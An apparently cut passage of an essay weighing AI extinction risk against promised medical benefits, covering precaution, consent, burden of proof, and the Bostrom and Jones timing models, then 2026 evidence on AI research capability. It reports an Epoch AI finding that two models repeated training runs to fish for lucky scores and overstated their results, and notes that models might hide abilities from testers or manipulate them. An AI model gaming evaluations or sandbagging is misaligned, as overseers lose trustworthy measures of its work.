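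The suit shows that a warning can hurt a company, because opponents can use it to seek a ban. It doesn't show what the company's leaders intended, since someone who wanted publicity in 2015 would not have foreseen a lawsuit in 2026. The suit also counts against the claim that the warnings are a distraction. One plaintiff, Public Citizen, is a consumer group, and the complaint cites both the risk of extinction and break-ins that have already happened. Anthropic's sale of shares went ahead a week later, and the judge has yet to rule.

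### Companies that send both messages

The complaint also quotes a 2015 remark by Altman that fits the one-story view well. He said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but in the meantime "there will be great companies created". Belsunces Gonçalves includes human survival among the uncertainties that sustain "deep hype", and Altman, a founder, used that uncertainty to introduce a business opportunity.

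More recently, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI, and asking for more government investment in protecting hospitals and water systems. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses them of fighting safeguards at the same time. Public Citizen opposes several of these companies in court, and a company can reasonably support one safeguard and oppose another. But the letter asks the government to spend money, and does not commit the signatories to slowing down.

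The one-story view is most convincing when, as in these statements, a company describes a danger and asks for nothing that would limit its own work. It is less convincing when people ask for a halt. Some companies fall in between. Swenson reports that some chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up, which would cost them sales unless their rivals slowed down too. It helps to ask what the speaker would lose if everyone believed the warning and acted on it. Coxon lost his job, while Anthropic would have lost much less under the bill it circulated in Congress, because the bill made it so hard to block a model.

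## If a possible disaster is a reason to stop, is a possible cure a reason to hurry?

Some people who want AI stopped and some who want it built fast argue in the same way. Something enormous might happen, they say, so governments should act now, whatever the odds. The trouble is that this supports both sides:

1. Suppose the mere possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough to do whatever might prevent it.
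2. Advanced AI might kill everyone, so governments should stop it.
3. An engineered virus might also kill everyone, and advanced AI might be the only thing that could defeat it, so governments should build advanced AI.
4. Governments cannot both stop AI and build it.
5. A mere possibility therefore cannot settle what they should do.

A cure for ageing and disease can replace the virus in step 3, if the deaths of everyone now alive count as a catastrophe. The resulting argument works only against people who ignore likelihood. It doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely, or that stopping and building are equally wise.

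The philosopher Neil Manson made the general point in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), a paper about environmental policy. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm even without proof that it will happen. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that Manson found three parts in every version: a harm, a standard of evidence linking some activity to it, and a remedy. He called one version the "catastrophe principle". In it, the harm is catastrophic and a mere possibility is enough evidence.

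Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelievers might suffer forever. Critics reply that God might instead punish those who believe only to protect themselves. In the same way, a precaution might lead to catastrophe. Limiting the principle to cases where the remedy cannot be catastrophic doesn't help, because nobody can rule out a catastrophic remedy either.

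The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary regulation. He accepts a weak precautionary principle, which lets officials act before they have decisive evidence. But he argues that a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health or safety, ends up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". For example, the long trials that protect patients from bad drugs also keep good ones from patients who need them.

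The expense of a regulation can itself cause deaths. Sunstein discusses a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million and might have saved over 100 lives a year or as few as six. By one disputed estimate, every $7 million spent on regulation causes a death, because the expense makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. On that estimate, the arsenic rule would cause almost 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse the estimate, but a strict believer in precaution could not ignore it.

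Defenders of precaution answer that few people hold the strong version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and case studies suggest that the harms of regulating and of not regulating are rarely evenly matched. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would let people choose the option with the least bad worst case only when nobody has a reliable idea of the odds, the threats are realistic, the other options have unacceptable worst cases, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

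That last condition is hard to apply to AI, because a patient with motor neurone disease cares a great deal about getting a cure ten years sooner, even if a healthy thirty-year-old may care little. The demand for realistic threats also means that both sides must offer evidence. Someone who wants AI as a defence against pandemics has to show that it would help and that no safer remedy would do. Telescopes and spacecraft, for example, may be enough to defend against asteroids.

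The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried its own 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98^35).

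### What waiting costs and what it buys

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people should give the prophecy of doom "greater heed" than the prophecy of bliss. Turner and Hartzell complain that he never said how much greater. He also needs a reason to treat the two differently. The most obvious is that extinction is permanent, whereas a government that has been too slow can still speed up. If a pause in AI development moves a cure for Alzheimer's disease from 2035 to 2045, everyone alive in 2045 can still have it.

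But a patient who dies in 2040 never gets a cure that arrives later. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die every year, and the delay is irreversible for each of them. On a person-affecting view, extinction and a very long delay have similar worst cases, because everyone now alive dies in both, though much sooner with extinction. They are still very different on an impersonal view.

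This is the most serious objection to waiting, but 62 million a year is an upper limit on the deaths that waiting could cause. Those deaths are nearly certain, but AI might not have prevented them, and even if it did lead to cures, the pause might not be what delayed them. For example, a year's pause in training the largest models would not delay a drug that is already in trials. Weighing the deaths a pause would cause against a lower risk of extinction requires a numerical model such as Bostrom's.

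Economists have another argument for waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who are uncertain about an outcome and expect to learn more should put extra value on options they can reverse. A country that leaves a rainforest standing can still cut it down later, but it can't easily get the forest back once it has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can allow a powerful AI system now or in ten years, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, allowing it now is worth 100, but allowing it in ten years is worth only 80, because people miss a decade of benefits. If it is unsafe, it causes a permanent loss of 300.

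| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then allow it | 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 300 | 4 |
| Wait, learn whether it is safe, and allow it only if it is | 0.8 × 80 | 64 |

Waiting is better here only because of what people learn from testing the system. Tests that never reject a safe system need to catch only a little over a quarter of unsafe ones for waiting to be the better choice. But suppose most people who need the system will die within the decade, so that it is worth only 20 if it comes late. Waiting is then worth 16 even with perfect tests, and the government should allow the system now.

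The example also assumes that people learn something during the ten years, which is doubtful if they can study only much weaker systems. For many of the assumptions he tried, Bostrom found it best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the real system during the pause. Häggström's criticism of present safety tests suggests why a pause at that point could come too late. A capable model might hide its abilities from the testers or manipulate them, and the company has to run the model to test it.

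Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Greenhouse gases emitted while governments wait stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. If a government waits to regulate AI, companies may release a model that nobody can recall. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should make radical efforts to preserve options. A mere possibility can support that advice without contradiction, because an irreversible launch and an irreversible ban would both close off options. Training inspectors, for example, would be useful whether a government later slows down or goes ahead.

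### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but this rule is hard to extend to a whole planet. Häggström concedes that if everyone had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, his later reply to Bostrom, says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word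 about consent" and finds this shockingly elitist. Bostrom does say that his paper leaves out other factors that are important for choosing the best timeline overall.

People who are dying have not consented to a delay either. If a healthy majority votes to wait, it imposes the harm of waiting on a sick minority, much as a company that hurries imposes a risk on everyone. Some philosophers reply that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to do them good, so a lost cure counts for less than a death the government causes. That reply works better for a government that declines to fund research than for one that forbids it, because forbidding research, like stopping a surgeon from operating, is more than a failure to help.

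Still, voters can replace a legislature that delays AI and have the delay repealed, whereas a company can release a dangerous model without their approval. Consent is therefore a good reason for the public to make the decision, but it doesn't determine what the public should decide. There is also no institution that could hold the worldwide vote Häggström wants.

The people who gain may also differ from those who lose. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that the benefits of taking risks with the climate go almost entirely to the affluent people who take them, while the harm falls mainly on poor countries. An AI company's founders could likewise become enormously rich, while a farmer who never uses their products shares the danger. But the founders would die too if AI killed everyone, and the farmer's children may need new medicines more than the founders' children do. Precaution can also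 hurt the poor. Sunstein notes that a ban on the pesticide DDT is probably justified in rich countries but likely to do harm in some poor ones. An eighty-year-old has more to gain from hurrying than a child does, and fewer years to lose if it goes wrong.

### Certain benefits, speculative risks

Lawyers on both sides use the difference between certain and uncertain effects. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They rely on the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They also recall the small island states, whose representative said in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," as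 those states pressed for early action on climate change.

Scholars disagree about whether this principle binds states outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues therefore also appeal to the human right to life, but that right also supports the promises. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which they cite, encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

By contrast, the legal scholar John McGinnis wanted governments to support "friendly AI" in *Accelerating AI* (2010), partly because faster progress in AI would help people assess the dangers of other technologies. This resembles step 3 of the symmetry argument, though he gives a reason and not just a possibility. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) argued that the case against regulating AI for existential risk at that time was overwhelming. McGinnis asked why anyone should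 discount the benefits of innovation more than the risks of harm, which treats the two alike. But he also contrasted the "certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of any consensus that AI threatens humanity's existence, as Druzin and colleagues quote him.

Both sides cite Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. McGinnis uses its criticism of strong precaution, while Druzin and colleagues point to its exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, Sunstein recommends a large margin of safety, achieved by the cheapest means. Druzin and colleagues add that the test for a precaution in international law is whether it is cost-effective, not whether its benefits exceed its costs. These arguments address the complaint that the risk is unproven, but not the fear of losing a cure, because even the cheapest way to prevent extinction could delay treatments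 that people need.

A better answer to McGinnis is to ask which benefits are certain. People already pay to use AI to translate documents and write software. For these uses his contrast holds, because the benefits exist and extinction remains a forecast. But a limit on training more powerful models would leave today's models in use. People would lose whatever the next models would have added. Some of that is easy to predict, such as somewhat better software, but the end of disease is not. So nobody can use the certainty of today's benefits to show that a cure for ageing is less speculative than extinction.

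McGinnis could reply that regulators would restrict useful work by mistake, since he thinks they cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous. A clumsy rule could indeed deprive people of benefits that are nearly certain. But his own remedy has the same problem, because officials would have to recognise AI that poses no existential threat in order to subsidise it. A mistaken subsidy would probably do less damage than a mistaken ban. But he described the risks as "not imminent" before ChatGPT was released, and AI's progress since then has made that description much harder to defend.

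### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is poor, the decision can depend on who has to supply it. In 1998 a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread declared that people who want to carry out an activity should have to prove their case, and that the public should not have to prove the opposite. Häggström likewise thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. International law hasn't gone that far. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

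One practical reason to put much of the burden of proof on developers is that they know most about their systems. A company that can sell a product until somebody proves it dangerous may prefer not to look for dangers, while a company that must first show the product is safe has a reason to investigate. The company would only have to meet an agreed standard, since nobody could prove safety with certainty.

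In deciding who must justify their position, it makes more sense to look at who would bear the consequences of a mistake than at who wants a change. If the burden of proof always fell on whoever wanted a change, it would shift from a safety law's supporters to its opponents as soon as the law passed, even though nobody had learned anything new.

If a private investment in AI fails, the investors bear most of the loss. A company has to give them honest information, but it doesn't have to prove to the public that AI will cure cancer. An investor can reasonably back a project with a 10% chance of success if the reward is large enough. Someone who wants the government to block the investment because of the risk of extinction should have to show how it endangers other people. Paying for a data centre doesn't release a dangerous model, although investors who have spent billions on the centre may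 later resist any limit on its use.

Permission to deploy is different, because other people bear the risk. The developer should have to show an independent regulator that the system is safe enough, and the standard should be stricter where the possible damage is greater. The strictest standard should apply only if critics give some credible evidence of serious danger. Otherwise, they could block any product by imagining a disaster. A promised cure can count in the developer's favour if the developer shows that this particular system would help find it. For the most capable models, the regulator may need to see the safety evidence before the developer's own staff start using them.

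People who want to remove an existing rule should have to show legislators that it is holding back a real benefit and that removing it would not expose others to serious harm. President Trump's order of January 2025 revoked earlier AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". Even if that description was right, it doesn't identify any cures the policies were delaying. The rule's defenders should also have to show that it is useful. If officials collect incident reports for five years and never act on one, a developer can fairly ask why it should keep writing them. But if lobbyists urge a legislator to repeal New York's 72-hour reporting rule so that AI can cure cancer, the legislator should ask which treatment the reports would delay.

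## What happens when benefits and extinction enter one calculation?

Weighing a delayed cure against a risk of killing everyone requires measuring both in the same unit. People have used possible lives, consumption and years of life expectancy. Depending on what they count, they end up accepting almost no risk of extinction or a risk as high as 97%.

### Counting everyone who might live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives are lost while the energy of the stars goes unused. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10^13, and supposed that each could support 10^10 people, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about 3 × 10^9 seconds, every second of delay in settling the stars means the loss of about 3 × 10^13 possible lives. Bostrom gave the figure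 as "over ten trillion". With simulated minds running on computers, he thought the loss could be 10^38 lives per century.

This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Let V be the value of one year of that settled future, L the number of years it lasts, and s the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it. The future is then worth s × V × L. Raising s by one percentage point adds 0.01 × V × L, while a delay of d years costs s × V × d. The two are equal when

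d = 0.01 × L / s

Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilization could last one billion years and its chance of survival is close to 100%, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

V cancels out because it is on both sides of the comparison, so whether to hurry depends on how long the future lasts and not on the trillions of lives in it. If the settled future lasted only a thousand years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about ten years, and hurrying might be sensible. If there is only a 1% chance that people could ever settle the stars, both sides are divided by 100 and the ranking stays the same. The enormous loss from delay and the even larger loss from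 extinction depend on the same speculative future, so nobody can consistently use that future to argue for caution and then call it fantasy when someone else uses it to argue for haste.

The result is less clear on a person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom placed this in "the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. But he also thought no one should put the chance of radical life extension in our time below about 1%, because forecasters had so often been wrong about technology. Even a 1% chance of an astronomically long life could outweigh almost everything else, so a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety.

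This is close to possibilistic reasoning in favor of a promise, because the promised benefit is so large that it outweighs almost any doubt. Forecasters' poor record is a good reason not to say "never", but it does not show that the probability is 1% rather than 0.01%. It is an equally good reason not to dismiss a warning of extinction.

### Growth against a yearly risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses consumption as his unit, which economists can price. He imagines people running an advanced AI for T years. Each year it raises consumption per person at a rate g and has a chance δ of killing everyone. If consumption starts at c₀, it reaches c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk come at the start. If humanity survives, each person then consumes c every year.

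Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming c in a year, with death counting as zero. The best T is the one that makes e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) as large as possible. One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. People should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

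u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Jones compares the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, with the ratio of growth to extinction risk from AI. He puts the value of a year of life at about 6 for an average American, since it is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 a year. He assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, which gives a ratio of 10. A year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so on these numbers they should run the AI until that value has risen from 6 to 10.

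How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If c is consumption relative to today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c). It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, which means people consume e^4, or about 55, times as much as now. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

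Economists often assume that the value of extra money falls faster than this. In one standard version, utility is 7 − 1/c. An average American today has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth could raise anyone's above 7. Under this assumption, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. People should therefore stop after about 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a total risk of about 4%.

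Both results match the figures in the paper, but they depend heavily on inputs that Jones calls "completely made up". If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below 6, so in this model people should never start the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Halving growth from 10% to 5% has the same effect, because the result depends only on the ratio of growth to risk.

The answer also depends on how rich a person is. Jones notes that poor people would accept larger gambles because they have more to gain from growth. With the second kind of utility, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total extinction risk of about 11%.

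### When AI also saves lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and lets AI reduce ordinary deaths. With the faster-falling kind of utility, lifetime wellbeing is

7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate, and 0.01 is the rate at which the future counts for less, after allowing for births. Without AI, Jones assumes a death rate of 1% and growth of 2%, which gives a total of 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10% and does nothing else, the total is about 342. People should then accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the total is about 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

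Infinite consumption without any fall in the death rate would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk only to about 7%. People soon run out of uses for more money, whereas a death prevented by a cure counts for as much as a death caused by AI. On these assumptions, only the promised medical gains can justify a large risk of extinction. If the chance of halving mortality were only 10%, a case Jones does not consider, the acceptable risk would drop from 29% to about 8%.

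Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can make people accept a larger risk. If AI halves mortality and the future counts almost as much as the present, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because the two papers consider different choices. In Jones's model, people either adopt AI now or never have it, so refusing it deprives every later generation of longer lives, whereas Bostrom assumes that people who wait can still get all the benefits later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while people make it safer.

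### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000).

How much to spend also depends on whether the money does any good. Jones begins with a rough estimate of the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

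0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

The first 0.01 is the effectiveness of spending, meaning that 1% more money cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The second 0.01 is a 1% risk of extinction, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the other inputs. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. For the United States, 1% of GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. These results count only people alive today.

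Jones would recommend spending nothing if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1% and his other main assumptions stayed the same. People who fear extinction are accused of ignoring the odds, but his advice depends on them. His weakest assumptions are about how well the spending would work. In his main case, spending can eliminate at most half the risk, and a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it, but nobody has measured either figure. He also compares AI with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

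People who believe the promises have no reason to object to this kind of spending in principle. If AI leads to cures, the lives it puts at risk will be longer, and so more worth protecting.

### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom leaves out future generations and asks how long people now alive can expect to live. He puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If superintelligence could keep everyone at that rate for good, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

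(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At exactly 97%, life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, so people would be accepting almost certain death for an average gain of two years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the inequality supports a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity if the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Few of the 97% would agree that longer lives for the survivors make up for their deaths. Jones likewise treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people see these as different and might want a stricter limit on risk.

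### When to launch

People do not have to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long they should wait for AI to become safer. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). Safety work reduces the risk at a rate r, so a launch after t years has a risk of x × e^(−rt). Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

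(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the formula gives 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, so people should wait until then and launch, accepting the remaining chance of extinction.

The best wait is shorter if safety work goes very fast, because it soon finishes most of the job. It is also shorter if safety work hardly helps, because waiting then achieves little. (One of Bostrom's published figures seems to be a slip. For a risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

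All of this assumes that a year of life in the 33rd century counts for as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, so that each later year counts for 3% less than the one before. These are his results for an initial risk of 50%:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch at once | Never launch |
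| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

With discounting, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 full years, and an expected 40 are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now, if the alternative is never launching, drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom says such changes do not overturn his basic result, which is true if safety work goes quickly. If it goes slowly, discounting changes the answer from "launch at once" to waiting decades or never launching. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the first three rows return to "launch at once".

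The speed of safety work therefore matters a great deal. Bostrom recommends a brief pause before full deployment. He assumes that once a finished system exists, safety work will advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and then slow down. That pattern is a guess about systems no one had built when he wrote.

He also considers what would happen if medicine made great progress without superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then be no worse for them than waiting about ten years is now. The calculation should therefore count only the promised benefits that superintelligence would add to the medicine people would have anyway.

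Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, drive the work into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban.

### If the benefit is doubtful

Bostrom's inequality takes it for granted that a superintelligence that spares humanity will also rejuvenate it. The following calculation, which is not his, drops that assumption. Suppose that the 1,400 years arrive with probability p, and that otherwise nothing changes and people live for another 40 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if

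(1 − x) × [1,400p + 40(1 − p)] > 40

which is the same as x < 34p / (1 + 34p). If p is 1%, the highest acceptable risk is 0.34/1.34, or about 25%. If p is 0.1%, it is about 3%. The table adds two variations, one with Bostrom's 3% discount rate and one in which the benefit is a rise from 40 years to 60:

| Chance that the benefit arrives (p) | Highest acceptable risk: 1,400 years | 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 60 years |
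|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

The recommendation depends on how much people doubt the benefit, and it is hard to say how much they should. In the five-step chain for ending disease, a 50% chance at each step makes p, the probability of the benefit, about 3%, and a 25% chance at each step makes it about 0.1%. Without discounting, a p of 3% would justify a risk of extinction of about 50%, while a p of 0.1% would justify a risk of only about 3%.

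Even people who doubt the benefits may have reason to accept a large risk, though. In the first column, someone who is 99% sure that the 1,400 years will never arrive should still accept a one-in-four chance that everyone dies. The benefit is so large that even a small chance of it can outweigh the risk, and some arguments about extinction rely on the size of the loss in the same way. In the other two columns, the same person should refuse even a 1% risk. The calculation favours a very large gamble only for people who think the cure is fairly likely or who care about distant centuries almost as much as about next year.

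Doubting that AI will become very powerful reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the highest acceptable risk from a system that is that powerful. That limit falls only if people doubt the benefits more than the danger, for example if they expect superintelligence but doubt that anyone can reverse ageing.

### Who is left out

Häggström, who also complained that nobody had asked the public for consent, objects to what Bostrom chose to count. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in what people do now. But his 2026 paper postpones the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause" because Bostrom can answer anyone who calls the conclusion reckless by saying he was only working out what one moral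 view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which calculations they publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before the other calculations are ready.

He also thinks that the paper misses what people want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and a person with a fatal illness might answer differently. But Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this by counting extra years for somewhat less as life gets longer, which makes the best waits longer in many cases.

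In an online discussion of the paper, its author replied to readers who had raised similar objections. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thought it was worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible view. He accepted that people might well cite the paper for more than it claims. He also pointed out that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to counting everyone who might ever live. Their budgets support this point, but a legislator who spends little on the distant future may still think that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

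Another calculation that Bostrom does not make shows how much this matters. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for 10,000 years, and that those years count fully. Extinction then costs an extra 10,000 years of life for every person now alive, and launching is worthwhile only if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000

The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 12%, even though the promised cure is still assumed to be certain. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it falls to about 0.14%. These figures compare launching now with never launching, so considering the option of waiting for a safer system could lower them further. But a million-year future is speculative too. If it has only a 1% chance, the highest acceptable risk goes back up to about 12%.

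## How much of the promised benefit has been shown?

To deliver what its promoters promise, AI has to match the best human experts and then make discoveries. People have to turn those discoveries into products and treatments. Hospitals, schools and companies then have to adopt them, and most of the population has to benefit. By December 2026 there was strong evidence for the first two steps, at least in mathematics and programming. The evidence for the later steps comes mostly from trials of much more modest tools.

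### Reaching expert level

In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems, each known to have a solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems at a cost of $1,888. Astra by itself solved seven for $36. A system based on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every answer it submitted. The experts also thought only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

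These results support the capability premise in one field. How soon AI can match the best experts in other fields depends largely on whether it can speed up AI research, because that could speed up progress in all of them.

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and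 including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models are becoming harder to assess.

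The research group Epoch AI tested AI on a harder task, inventing a new training method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and told them to beat a strong existing method. Human researchers had recently done so with a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither model had seen their paper. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

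Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score well by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI was far from automating AI research, though they add that progress had been exceptionally fast.

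METR and Epoch AI can both be right. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can help a team work much faster even if it contributes no good research ideas. Epoch AI also tested public models, while Anthropic's staff could use stronger unreleased ones. But Amodei's "country of geniuses" would have to work without ideas from human researchers, which is closer to what Epoch AI tested.

### When forecasters expect it

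The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted strongly to METR's estimate. Its forecasters define the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

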